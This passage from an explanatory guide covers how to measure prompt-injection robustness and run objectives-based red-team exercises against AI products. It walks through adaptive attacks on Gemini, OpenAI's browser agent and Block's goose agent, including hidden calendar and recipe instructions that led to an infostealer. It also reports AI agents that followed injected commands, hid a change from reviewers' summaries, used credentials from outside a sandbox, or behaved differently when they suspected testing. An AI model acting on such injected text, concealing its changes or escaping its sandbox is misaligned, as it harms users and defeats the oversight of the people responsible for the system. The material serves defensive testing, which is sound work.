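A low success rate per attempt can add up over many attempts. A criminal with a mailing program can make 200 in a morning. If each independently succeeds with probability 0.005, all 200 fail with probability 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the chance of at least one success is about 63 per cent.

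The 63 per cent assumes independent attempts by an attacker who picks a cell at random for every email. If he instead picks one cell at random and sends the same email 200 times, he succeeds only if that cell is one of the seven that produced violations, a chance of about 3 per cent. If he already knows about the invoice attack, his first email has a 96 per cent chance of succeeding. All three figures are consistent with an average of 0.5 per cent, so the company needs to know how an attacker would choose cells.

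Some of the attacks in the 233 cells with no violations may still work occasionally. If an attack's true success rate is *p*, the chance of 25 clean runs is (1 − *p*)²⁵. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is 1 minus the 25th root of 0.05, or about 0.11, so a clean row of 25 does not rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, an attack that works one time in nine. This upper limit on *p* is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs.

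The testers need 299 clean runs to bring the limit below 1 per cent, and about 3,000 to bring it below 0.1 per cent. Getting below 0.1 per cent for all 240 cells would take more than 700,000 runs. The company will have to choose a few cells for close study, presumably those where a single success would be disastrous, and accept rough answers for the rest.

The same arithmetic limits how well testers can check the grader for missed violations. If they read 300 of the 5,910 unflagged runs and find no violations, up to 1 per cent of the unflagged runs could still contain one. That would be 59 missed violations, nearly twice as many as the testers had already found. A better check is to add 100 known violations to the runs and count how many the grader flags.

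Even a long run of failed attacks is evidence only about attacks like those in the test. The software developer Willison (2026) commented on an AI assistant that had withstood 6,000 prompt injection attempts. By the approximation above, similar attempts would succeed less than 0.05 per cent of the time. Willison still wouldn't recommend using such a system where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attack might succeed.

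### Attackers that learn

The 6,000 runs are a *static attack*, one fixed before the testers see the defence. An *adaptive attack* is one that the attacker revises in response to the defence. Automation makes adaptive attacks practical by dividing the work among three programs. An attacker model writes a hostile input, the target responds, and a grader checks whether the attack worked. The attacker model uses that result to write a better input, and the cycle repeats.

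The simplest attacker is an ordinary language model instructed to try again when an attack fails. A *trained attacker* is a model that developers have adjusted to produce successful attacks more often, usually through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for attacks that work.

A fixed prompt set suits the product manager's comparison of two versions. An adaptive attacker is better at finding weaknesses, but it writes different inputs for each target and usually finds more if it runs longer. Its success rate means little without the number of tries. A company that can afford both should use the fixed set to track changes and the attacker to search for new weaknesses.

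In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemini models as agents that read email and calendars. The simulated attacker wanted a secret, such as a passport number, from the user's earlier conversation with the model. The attacker could plant text in an incoming email or calendar event, but knew neither the secret nor the conversation.

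For each scenario, the researchers created 2,000 artificial conversations with different secrets and divided them into training, validation and test sets. An automated attacker refined its text on batches from the training set. The researchers then planted the finished text in conversations that the attacker hadn't used. Each of these conversations counted as one attempt, which succeeded only if the model called the mail or calendar function with the correct secret. For mail, the message also had to go to the attacker's address. Writing out the command as text didn't count.

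The results cover three methods of refining attacks. In *Tree of Attacks with Pruning* (TAP), an attacker model produces variations and keeps those that come closest to causing the desired action. *Actor-Critic* pairs a model that writes attacks with another that suggests improvements. *Beam Search* adds random fragments of text and keeps those that make the desired action more likely. In every setting, at least one method succeeded on more than 70 per cent of test conversations against a version of Gemini 2.0 with no defences against prompt injection. A highly successful attack text cost less than ten dollars to produce.

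Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks of this kind. Shi and colleagues tested it with 1,799 prompts containing attacks that had worked well on Gemini 2.0, and the success rate fell from 92 per cent on the older model to 18 per cent on the new one. But when the attackers could adapt to Gemini 2.5, TAP succeeded 53.6 per cent of the time in the email scenario and 94.6 per cent in the calendar scenario. The training data included the email function but not the calendar function, which may explain part of the gap between the two scenarios. Beam Search's success rate dropped to 4.2 per cent in the email scenario and zero in the calendar scenario.

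Shi and colleagues conclude that the static test alone would have led them to overestimate the model's robustness. The evidence supports this, although the figures of 18 and 94.6 per cent aren't strictly comparable. The lower figure covers many attack texts and five tools, while the higher one is for the single best text in one scenario. They also chose that text by its score on the test conversations, which slightly inflates the higher figure.

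The high figure isn't an estimate for Google's products either, because the researchers attacked the model directly, without the products' guardrails, and assumed that it would always retrieve the planted text. When they added a warning against revealing private information, TAP's rate in the calendar scenario fell to 6.2 per cent.

Adapting an attack to a defence doesn't always make it more effective. Across eight defences for Gemini 2.0 and three attack methods, the adaptive version did at least as well as the static one in 16 of 24 cases and worse in the other eight. Shi and colleagues suspect that in those eight, the defence gave the attack's search unhelpful feedback but left the model vulnerable. Testers should therefore run static attacks as well as adaptive ones.

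OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained to target an agent that operates a web browser. The attacker can send a draft attack to a simulator, which predicts what the agent would do and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revises and retests the draft several times before committing to a final version. It has an advantage over real criminals, who don't see the agent's full reasoning.

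In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker plants an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email and instead sends the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI reports that its attacker can steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps and found strategies that human testers missed. The company used these attacks to train a new version of the agent and improve the safeguards around it.

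OpenAI's work is good evidence that such attacks exist and that the company looked for them seriously. But OpenAI published no attack success rate or count of attempts, so readers can't tell how much rarer the attacks became after the fixes, which is what a buyer of the browser would most like to know.

### Counting attempts in recent system cards

Developers now often publish prompt-injection results in *system cards*, documents that describe a new model and the tests it went through. The results are hard to compare because developers count attempts in different ways.

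*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results from a benchmark that measures whether an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 20.0 per cent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time. Comparing Sol's single-attempt rate with Opus 5's 15-attempt rate would make the two models look nearly equal.

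If attempts were independent, a 3.1 per cent chance of success per attempt would grow to about 38 per cent over 15 attempts, nearly twice the observed figure. The same pattern is clearer in an older model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that model's success rates on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan as 4.7 per cent for one attempt, 33.6 per cent for ten and 63 per cent for a hundred. If those attempts were independent, the rates would be about 38 per cent for ten and 99 per cent for a hundred.

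The likely reason is that some targets are much weaker than others. If attempts succeed 9.4 per cent of the time in half the scenarios and never in the other half, the average success rate is 4.7 per cent. After a hundred attempts on each scenario, nearly all the weak ones have been breached and none of the strong ones, so the overall rate levels off at about 50 per cent. The developer therefore has to measure the hundred-attempt rate rather than calculate it from the single-attempt rate.

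VentureBeat explains that, in Anthropic's tests of its browser agent, the per-attempt rate is the share of all attack attempts that work, while the per-scenario rate is the share of test environments in which at least one attempt works. If every environment gets the same number of attempts, the per-scenario rate is never lower than the per-attempt rate. For Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, the per-attempt rate was 31.5 per cent without safeguards and 0.5 per cent with them. With the safeguards on and the model's "thinking" mode off, a setting that a buyer might not think to ask about, no attack worked in any of the 129 environments.

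Its successor, Opus 5, did better still. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on its browser agent failed in all 129 scenarios. "Solved" is too strong a word, because by the calculation for clean runs, the true attack success rate per scenario could still be as high as about 2.3 per cent, even if the scenarios are a fair sample of what the agent will meet on the web.

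Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in the card. However, it also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

OpenAI has presented its results differently, with VentureBeat noting that it gave GPT-5.5 a "robustness" score against known attacks, where higher is better. A score of 97 on such a scale could describe the same performance as an attack success rate of 3 per cent. For GPT-5.6, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates when the attack came directly through the chat and higher ones when it came through tools and outside content, which is how most attacks would reach the email assistant. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September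 2026) at least separates different kinds of attack, with sections for static jailbreak tests, jailbreaks over several turns and prompt injection.

Models are easier to compare when one tester runs the same attacks against all of them. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes a public tracker in which Gray Swan does this. The probability that at least one of 15 prompt-injection attacks would compromise a model ranged from 2.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3 per cent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A spread that wide is unlikely to result from how successful attacks were counted.

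| Test | What counts as an attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5, static (Shi and colleagues) | One prompt with an attack made for the older model | 18% of 1,799 prompts |
| Gemini 2.5, adaptive (Shi and colleagues) | One unseen conversation with the best attack text found | TAP: 53.6% (email), 94.6% (calendar) |
| Atlas browser agent (OpenAI) | Not published | No rate published |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Schneier) | One try, or up to 15 tries with any success counted | 3.1%, or 20.0% |
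| Opus 4.8 browser agent (VentureBeat) | One try in one of 129 environments | 31.5% without safeguards, 0.5% with |
| Opus 5 browser agent (The Decoder) | One of 129 scenarios | 0% |

### How a test can mislead

Near-duplicate prompts make a test look larger than it is. A set of 3,000 prompts may contain only forty ideas, each with 75 slight variations. Testers can detect this by grouping prompts by idea. If whole groups succeed or fail together, the test has about forty independent results, and one extra idea could change the success rate noticeably.

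Test prompts can also end up in a model's training data. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) lists contamination and data leakage among the reasons benchmark scores can be falsely high. This can happen without dishonesty. If the email company sends its supplier the thirty successful attacks as a fault report, and the supplier trains the next version on them, that version will score very well on the old test. The test is still useful for checking that those thirty faults stay fixed, but it no longer measures how the assistant handles attacks it wasn't trained on.

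Testers can check whether this has happened by writing new prompts to the same plan. If these succeed much more often than the old ones, the old score makes the model look safer than it is. Keeping part of the set secret from the start is better. Shi and colleagues kept the conversations and secret values in their training data separate from those in the test, and held back some of the tools as well. Similarly, a developer who retrains against an automated attacker should test with a different one.

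An assistant that refuses every request leaks nothing but is useless. The testers should therefore include harmless requests that resemble the attacks, such as one from a clerk who needs to send the payroll file to the company's outside auditor, and report how many the assistant refuses. The warning that worked well for Gemini illustrates the problem, because Shi and colleagues point out that users sometimes want a model to share private data with people they trust.

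The two counts can give opposite impressions of the same model. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5.5 helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model, but it also refused malicious requests least often.

Shi and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, and they caution against mistaking a lack of ability for security. The email assistant can't leak the attachment if it can't find it, so the testers should also record how often it completes the user's legitimate task during the attacks.

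The hardest problem to detect is a model that behaves better because it recognises the test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a similar finding from OpenAI that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

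This makes some impressive improvements hard to interpret. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment for running software, and gave them tasks that mostly required breaking out. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of more than 1,800 scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. Better training may well account for most of the drop, but the newer model's suspicion could account for some of it, and the two percentages don't show how much each contributed.

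Testers who can read a model's reasoning can compare runs in which it mentions being tested with runs in which it doesn't. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so they should also vary how realistic the setting is. The email company's test mailbox might contain nine messages, all from "Test Supplier Ltd". They can repeat the same attacks in a mailbox with two thousand ordinary-looking messages and a supplier with a plausible name. If the leak rate rises, the original figure was probably too low. If it doesn't, they have ruled out one giveaway, but the model may still recognise the test from another.

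## Planning and running an objectives-based red team exercise

To answer the finance director's question about the payroll file, the company needs people to act as the criminals. How much it learns depends heavily on decisions it makes before they start.

### Choosing a harm and an attacker

In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe how Microsoft's AI red team works. They advise starting from the harm an attack could do and working backwards through the ways an adversary could cause it.

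A team can also start with a new technique and look for somewhere to use it. Fabian and Crisp list adapting published research to real products as a key duty of Google's AI red team. This keeps a company up to date, but the team may devise an ingenious attack on something nobody values. If the team starts from a harm instead, somebody in the company already cares whether an attack could cause it.

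Bullwinkel and colleagues look for likely harms by considering what the system can do and where people use it. A small model may be unable to read instructions in an unusual encoding, for example, so attacks that depend on one would waste the team's time. The setting matters because the same model can do far more damage when it summarises patients' records than when it helps with short stories.

The email assistant can send mail from the finance department's mailboxes, so the company might worry about theft of the payroll file, a payment to a false supplier, or an obscene message to every customer. Sinha and colleagues recommend estimating each AI asset's value to the organisation and how likely attackers are to exploit it. Suppose the company picks the payroll file because it contains the bank details of 900 people, which criminals can easily sell.

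The thieves get the file if the assistant sends it to them, if the clerk does, or if they log in to her mailbox. The assistant has to read and follow their instructions, and the outgoing mail filter has to let the attachment through. The clerk has to believe that the thieves are, say, the company's auditors. Laying out the routes like this can show which steps they share. An alarm on any outgoing message containing the payroll file would catch both the assistant and the clerk sending it, but not a thief who logs in and photographs the screen.

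Next the company needs to choose an attacker for the red team to emulate. *Threat intelligence* is information about who attacks organisations like this one, and how. Sinha and colleagues advise building attacker profiles from it and from the company's own system records, and updating them often. If the finance department received forty false invoices last year, and callers posing as auditors twice asked for staff records, the company already knows a good deal about how its attackers work.

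Red teams have less information about attacks on AI, which *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026) described in March 2026 as rare so far. Google's red team combines threat intelligence with recent research, and has found it very effective to add new attack methods to a threat actor's usual procedures. The email company could do this on a small scale by emulating a gang that already sends false invoices and adding one new method, prompt injection.

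The company also has to choose whether the team emulates the most likely attacker or the most capable one. The most likely attacker, here a gang, is usually the better choice for a first exercise because the company can afford to defend itself against one. A team emulating a foreign intelligence service would probably get the payroll file, and the company would learn little from that. Sinha and colleagues accept speculative attackers in research on emerging techniques, as long as the threat model is grounded in reality and the team sticks to it.

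### Writing the scenario

Google's team defines the attacker before considering how they would carry out the attack. The attacker's assumed capabilities need the most care, because overly generous ones can decide the result in advance. Some attacks, such as retraining the model, require inside access. If the scenario gives the payroll thieves that access, the company will learn what insiders could do and may mistake this for what outside thieves could do.

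The findings of an exercise can be disputed when it assumes an attacker who already has substantial access. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes an exercise in which the company's AI red team built a small software project that relied on a malicious library, then had OpenAI's coding agent Codex work on it. The library planted instructions that led Codex to add a long delay to the program and omit the change from its summary for human reviewers. NVIDIA acknowledges that an attacker who controls a library can already run code, and OpenAI concluded that the attack didn't significantly increase the risk that a compromised library already poses.

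OpenAI's objection is convincing about the delay, because malicious code that is already running could do worse. It is less convincing about the summary, because a reviewer who trusts the agent's summary might approve a change he would otherwise have questioned, and the library alone would have trouble causing that. Scenario writers can avoid such disputes by first listing what the attacker could do without the AI system, and then judging the exercise by what the AI system adds.

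A scenario can also make the attacker too weak. Sinha and colleagues repeat the criticism that jailbreak research often ignores easier ways to get the same material, such as a web search. Similarly, a red team in the payroll exercise that may use only the assistant could fail completely even though the clerk would have sent the file to anyone who phoned.

The objective should be something the team can fail to reach, such as "Get a complete copy of the payroll file out of the company within six weeks". The finance director can check that result himself. The time limit matters because a team with unlimited time would get past almost any defence. "Test the security of the assistant" is a poor objective because the team can hardly fail to test something, and any fault it finds will look like a success.

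A scenario for the email assistant could read as follows.

> The attackers are a group of four criminals who sell salary and bank details. They have robbed two firms of this size, both times by email and telephone. They have no login and no insider at the company. They know what the company has published, including the names of its finance staff and that those staff use the assistant, and they can buy a copy of the assistant to practise on. One of them is persuasive on the telephone. Another can write simple malicious programs but can't discover new flaws in well-maintained software. They will spend up to £5,000 and six weeks, because they have easier victims elsewhere. They want the September payroll file. As a stand-in, the company has put a file of invented employees in a finance clerk's mailbox, and the group succeeds if a complete copy reaches a computer outside the company. A photograph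 of a few rows is a partial success. The group starts with the company's public telephone number and the address for invoices. It may attack the assistant, the staff or the ordinary software, within the rules of engagement. If it has no foothold after three weeks, the company will give it the login of a junior employee in another department, and the report will say so. The exercise ends when the group has the file, six weeks have passed, or the defending team has closed every route the group can find. The defending team doesn't know the dates.

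Using invented employees follows Google's practice of creating synthetic accounts for its red team to attack. The budget and the easier victims are meant to make the team economise as real thieves do.

Giving the team a free login after three weeks is more debatable. Once the team has used it, the exercise can't show that outsiders could have got in. Without it, however, a team that can't get in never tests the internal alarms, and the company has paid for six weeks of work that tested only its outer defences. Providing the login is usually worthwhile if the report separates what the team did before using it from what it did afterwards.

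### Finding a route and changing it

The team starts by surveying the target. For an AI product, the team needs to know which text from outsiders the model reads and what the model can do after reading it. For the email assistant, that text includes messages, attachments and calendar entries.

The team can survey the company from outside, as the thieves would, or ask the engineers for the design documents. An outside survey is more realistic but could take half of the six weeks. The documents save time but may lead the team to a weakness that the thieves would never have found. A reasonable compromise is to use the documents and note how an outsider could have learned each fact the team relies on.

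The team then plans a route to its objective, and it should normally try simple methods first. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend these because real adversaries are more likely to use them. They cite a study of 100 web pages that seemed to have fooled a phishing detection model, in which the attackers had used tricks such as cropping or stretching a logo. Methods that require calculations inside the model take more resources.

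Fabian and Rosenblatt compare attacks on AI to social engineering, the manipulation of people, because neither works the same way every time. The payroll team therefore has to test a hidden instruction many times on its own copy of the assistant to learn roughly how often it works. It should also decide beforehand when to give up on a route, perhaps after twenty attempts or one week, because a team that enjoys prompt injection may otherwise keep trying it long after the thieves would have switched to phone calls.

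The report should include the routes the team abandoned and why each one failed. If the outgoing filter stopped the attachment, that is some evidence that the filter works, but a failure caused by the team's own web server being down is no evidence either way about the company's defences.

The team has to work stealthily if the exercise is meant to test the defenders. When Sophos, a security company, ran a penetration test with an AI agent, it made no attempt at stealth because it wanted coverage, speed and reproducible results. It welcomed the many alarms the agent set off. Sophos says a stealthy red team exercise would have required a different design.

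### Comparing notes with the defenders

Google requires its red team to keep a detailed log of everything it does. The log gives auditors a trail to follow and helps the defending team tell the exercise from a real attack. Afterwards, the two teams compare it with what the defenders detected and missed. For the email company, the comparison might look like this:

| Time | What the red team did | What the defenders saw |
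|---|---|---|
| Monday, 09:05 | Sent an invoice with hidden instructions | Nothing |
| Monday, 09:40 | Got the assistant to send the file, but the filter blocked it | An entry in the filter's log, which nobody read |
| Wednesday, 14:10 | Phoned the clerk as the company's auditor | Nothing. The clerk had doubts but didn't know whom to tell |
| Thursday, 11:30 | Received the file from the clerk | An alarm at 11:31, which somebody read at 16:50 |

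If the company read only the red team's column, it would conclude that the assistant's defences held and that the clerk needs training. By reading the defenders' column too, it can see that a blocked theft on Monday gave it three days' warning. The easiest fix is probably to have somebody read the filter's log.

The two teams should go through such a table together, because each has information that the other lacks. The red team may think it got past an alarm by being clever when in fact the alarm was broken. The defenders may have seen something odd on Wednesday and had a good reason to ignore it. Fabian and Rosenblatt also raise for discussion the possibility that a thief already has the sensitive data by the time an alarm reaches the defenders, as happened at the email company, where the alarm sounded after one minute but the file had already gone.

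According to Sinha and colleagues, the red team has to demonstrate each weakness and argue fairly for how serious it is, while the host organisation works with it on the repairs. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams develop the fixes. This frees the red team to attack the next product. However, the product team needs to understand the attack well enough to fix its cause, so it should send someone to the debrief.

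### Microsoft's scheme and two of its cases

Microsoft's red team describes each attack under five headings:

- The *system* is the model or application under test.
- The *actor* is the person whom the team emulates, who may be a scammer or an ordinary user who means no harm.
- The *TTPs* are the attacker's methods, which the team matches to MITRE's catalogues where it can.
- The *weakness* is whatever made the attack possible.
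- The *impact* is the harm that follows.

Bullwinkel and colleagues illustrate the scheme with an assistant that summarises a user's email. The actor is a scammer who sends an email with a hidden instruction for the assistant to show the user a malicious link. The technique is prompt injection, and the weakness is that the model has trouble telling instructions from data. The impact depends on the link, which might steal data or install malicious software when the user clicks it.

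Recording the weakness separately from the technique helps with repairs. If the company blocks white text on a white background, the weakness remains, and the scammer can hide his instruction some other way. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that one attack often exploits several weaknesses, and that a single weakness may need more than one repair. The scheme has no heading for what the defenders saw, so a team that wants to test the defenders has to add one.

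Between 2021 and October 2024, the team carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Not all of these operations were like the exercise against the payroll file. Some of the products were bare models, and many of the operations looked for harmful content, sometimes with an ordinary user as the actor. Two of the published cases do involve attacks on whole systems.

In one operation, the team first used prompt injections in a language rare in training data to find out which internal functions the application contained. It then planted instructions in material the model would read, and got the model to write a script that ran those functions. Finally, the team ran the script, which carried users' private data out of the system.

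Someone who tested only the model would have had nothing to steal, because the functions and the private data belonged to the application. The tester might have noticed that the model was less careful in some languages, and would certainly have seen that it could write scripts, which many customers want it to do, but neither observation would have looked like data theft. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't name the product or say whether defenders noticed, so the case shows that the route existed but not whether a real thief could have used it undetected.

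In the other case, the team scanned the services behind a product that used generative AI to process video and found an outdated version of a common component for handling video files. By uploading a specially made file, an attacker could make the company's server request internal resources on the attacker's behalf and potentially gain higher privileges. Security specialists call this *server-side request forgery*. The product's engineers updated the component and moved it to an isolated environment without network access.

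No prompt would have revealed this flaw, because it was in ordinary software and did not involve the model. But an ordinary penetration test could well have found it, since the component was old and the type of flaw was well known. The case is therefore a good argument for testing the whole system, but a weaker one for emulating a threat actor. The theft of private data supports emulation better, because each step made sense only to someone pursuing a goal.

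### Operation Pale Fire

The fullest public account of such an exercise comes from Block, an American payments company. Block developed goose, an open-source AI agent that its employees use for programming and other work. Goose can run commands on the user's computer, and extensions connect it to services such as calendars through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to tools. Block's *How We Red-Teamed Our Own AI Agent* states the question that guided the exercise: "In what ways could attackers leverage goose to compromise Block employees?"

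Block doesn't say when the operation took place. ZenML's *Red Teaming an Internal AI Agent Through Prompt Injection and Social Engineering*, a summary of a talk by the team, dates it to autumn 2024. Much of it probably ran in 2025, though, because Anthropic didn't publish MCP until late November 2024 and, according to the summary, some employees were using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025.

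Block's account is undated too, but it mentions that goose now belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, which was new in December 2025. ZenML lists the account under 2026. Two members of the team spoke about the operation at the BSidesSF security conference, which an attendee's notes, *bsidessf 2026* (2026), date to 22 March. ZenML's summary needs some caution on other points too, since it credits the calendar campaign with a success in one place and calls it a failure in another.

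The red team first surveyed the extensions that Block's employees commonly used, looking for any that would bring text from outsiders into the model's input. It chose Google Calendar, where an outsider could put an invitation on an employee's calendar without triggering the usual email and write anything in the description.

The team hid instructions there in characters that the model could read but people couldn't see. If an employee asked goose what was on the calendar that day, goose would read the instructions and run a fake update. This would fetch a program that imitated a common *infostealer*, malicious software that collects data from a victim's computer. Block's threat intelligence staff had advised on which real attacks to copy.

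The team sent the invitations at eight in the morning for a meeting at nine, with text encouraging people to ask goose about their day. After about 50 invitations, it hit a Google limit that hadn't appeared in its trials because it doesn't apply to invitations within an organisation. The team carried on at 50 a day and monitored its server for any computer that tried to fetch the program, but none had after about five days.

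Block offers several explanations for the attack's failure. Employees could choose among many models, and a text that worked on one might fail on another. Even a model it had worked on didn't always follow the instructions, and a full calendar or other extensions could change what the model did. The calendar extension also had a major update during the campaign, after which it often fetched the wrong dates and missed the invitation. Any of these could have stopped the attack, so the failure is poor evidence that goose resisted it.

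**The shared workflow.** The team kept sending invitations but changed their purpose. Goose users can share *recipes*, which are ready-made workflows with their own instructions. Goose added a recipe's instructions to its standing instructions, so they influenced the model more than text in a calendar entry did. Goose also showed little of a recipe's contents when loading it, so the team could hide their own instructions there.

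The new invitations included links to the recipe and a video meeting. Members of the red team joined the meeting, showed slides as if they were running an internal training session, and walked the employees through the recipe. Several requests reached the team's server, so the lure had worked. But the infostealer never ran, because a typo in the hidden instructions kept goose from downloading and starting it. According to ZenML, nobody had noticed the typo because goose had corrected it in the team's trials.

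The team fixed the error but was tired of the limit on invitations and wanted an approach that was certain to work. It contacted goose's developers through public channels and claimed to have found a bug in how recipes displayed Arabic. A team member with experience of right-to-left text made the bug look convincing. While trying to reproduce it, an employee opened and ran the recipe, which started the infostealer on the employee's laptop.

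Block's monitoring soon detected suspicious behaviour. The defending team isolated the affected machine and worked with the red team to trace the attack from the hidden instructions to their effects on the computer. According to ZenML, the infostealer's behaviour had triggered the alarm, and the defenders first asked through an agreed channel whether the activity belonged to the red team.

The defenders caught a familiar kind of malware after it had started, but they didn't catch the manipulation of the agent. This is still a success, because an attacker gains little from a prompt injection if the next step exposes him. Block reports that the response was quick but doesn't give the times, so readers can't judge how much a real infostealer would have taken. Readers also can't tell whether the defenders would have caught a less common program, or an attacker who got goose to read out files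 without installing anything. Block concluded that it needed a better view of what agents do on its computers.

The fixes addressed both the failed campaign and the successful one. Block changed its calendar settings so that invitations from unknown outsiders no longer appear automatically. Goose now shows a recipe's instructions when a user loads it, and removes the invisible characters. Its developers added a first version of a prompt injection detector, while the defending team improved its monitoring and added AI attacks to its response procedures. ZenML reports that attackers and defenders later ran a joint exercise and found that the invisible characters appeared as strange symbols in the logs, which provided another clue.

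### Rehearsals that hide the real conditions

Several of Pale Fire's setbacks came from trials that were easier than the real operation. The team missed the limit on invitations because it tested with internal accounts, and missed the typing error because goose corrected it. ZenML also reports that the team practised on calendars with two or three entries, while employees typically had eight to ten. On a fuller calendar, the model had more text to attend to besides the hidden instructions.

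The payroll team can avoid some of this by sending its rehearsal emails from an outside account to a mailbox as full as the clerk's. It should also rehearse the whole chain, until the file arrives on the team's own server. The team should check that each step did what it intended, because an agent that quietly fixes the attackers' mistakes in one run may not do so in the next.

The Pale Fire team later wished it had built an automated test of its hidden instructions across the available models and versions, according to ZenML. Such a test would have used systematic adversarial testing to support an objectives-based exercise. The team could have learned that the instructions worked on only one model before spending a week sending them out. A real gang might skip the test and attack other companies until the instructions worked, but a red team with one client and a deadline doesn't have that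 option.

Changes in the product during the exercise are harder to deal with. The company could freeze the assistant for six weeks to make the results easier to interpret, but that would delay repairs, and real thieves have to cope with updates too. Pale Fire's team suggested rehearsing and attacking on the same day where possible. The payroll team should at least record the version of the assistant and its extensions for every attempt, so that it can tell whether a defence stopped the attack or an update happened to break it.

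Pale Fire also shows why the objective needs a limit. Block asked how attackers could use goose, and no answer to that question would count as failure. The conference talk *How We Red-Teamed Our Own AI Agent* (Peedikayil and HS, 2026) gave a more specific aim, which was to get a program running on an employee's laptop from outside the company. A team can fail at this, but Block mentions no deadline or budget, and the team changed its approach until it succeeded. The result shows that a determined outsider could get in, but not how much time and money it would take or how many attackers would have given up after the first week.

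The team also had an advantage over an outsider, because it began by finding out which extensions Block's employees used, whereas an outsider would have had to guess. This probably made little difference, since the approach that worked needed only a public place to report bugs and a developer willing to help.

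## Assigning tests to stages of development and to people

The email company can waste a good test by running it on the wrong version of the product or assigning it to the wrong people. If it hires a team to act as the payroll thieves before the assistant has a mailbox, the team will have no file to steal. If it counts leaks and then replaces the model, the count will apply only to a version of the assistant that nobody will use.

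### Five stages

In their DEF CON talk, Brunner and colleagues match tests to three settings. A company that only uses a model through a supplier's interface may need only a conventional security red team. A company that develops models needs conventional red teaming of its infrastructure and supply chain, adversarial testing of the models, and an AI red team that takes part in research to anticipate threats. Products with a built-in model need the full combination.

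The advice on bought-in models is easy to misapply. The email company buys its model, but its assistant reads strangers' emails and can send files, so the assistant should be tested as a product. A conventional red team is more likely to be enough for a firm whose staff paste their own text into a translation service and read the result.

| Stage | Approach that fits | What it can reveal | Who does it |
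|---|---|---|---|
| Data and infrastructure | Conventional red teaming of the developer's network and suppliers | Whether somebody could alter the training data or steal the model | A security red team, internal or hired |
| Training checkpoints | Adversarial testing and capability tests | Weaknesses that the developer can still correct cheaply | The developer's testers, automated tools, outside evaluators with early access |
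| Release candidate | Adversarial testing with the full set of inputs | How often the model that customers will get breaks its rules | The developer's testers, subject experts, government institutes, public crowds |
| Integration into a product | Adversarial testing of the complete product, then objectives-based red teaming | The violation rate with real filters and permissions, and whether an attacker could reach a goal unnoticed | Product engineers for the count, an internal red team or contractors for the exercise |
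| Each later update | The fixed test set again, with a new exercise if attackers can now reach more | Whether old faults have returned or rates have changed | Product engineers with automated tools |

The email company joins at the integration stage, because its supplier handles everything before that.

Testers need to look for tampering with training data early because it is very hard to find later. Brunner and colleagues ask where the data comes from and who could alter it, and they warn that just running a downloaded model is dangerous. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) says that after training, a red team can check for tampering if it knows of a specific backdoor or has statistics about bias in the data. Without such a lead, the search has almost no chance of success. A tester who suspected the essay-grading model that rewarded the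 word "Serendipity" could try 50,000 words one at a time, but if the trigger were two words in a particular order, there would be 2.5 billion pairs to try.

A *checkpoint* is a copy of a model saved partway through training. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* reports that the company has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4. Such tests give a developer time to act on the findings, but the results may not hold for the released model. Later training can teach the model to refuse requests that the checkpoint granted, so the early result may overstate the released model's risk.

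Later training can also make a model worse. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by Apollo Research, a group that studies whether models deceive their developers, cites joint work with OpenAI on reinforcement learning. As that training progressed, models could increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions. A developer therefore can't treat a checkpoint's result as a worst case. The product's standing instructions, filters and tools usually come even later, and any of them can change the result again.

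In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI says it gave outside assessors of its o3 model early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. This is sensible if the assessors have time to repeat their most important tests on the final version.

A team can't emulate an attacker until there is a system to attack. Brunner and colleagues list AI deployed in a live product as one ingredient of an AI red team, along with technical expertise and an attacker's mindset. A bare model has no mailbox, no permissions, no staff to deceive and no defenders watching for intruders. A team playing the payroll thieves could ask it to write a false invoice, but this would be adversarial testing with an added scenario. Before deployment, the developer's network is a better target because it holds the training data and the model itself.

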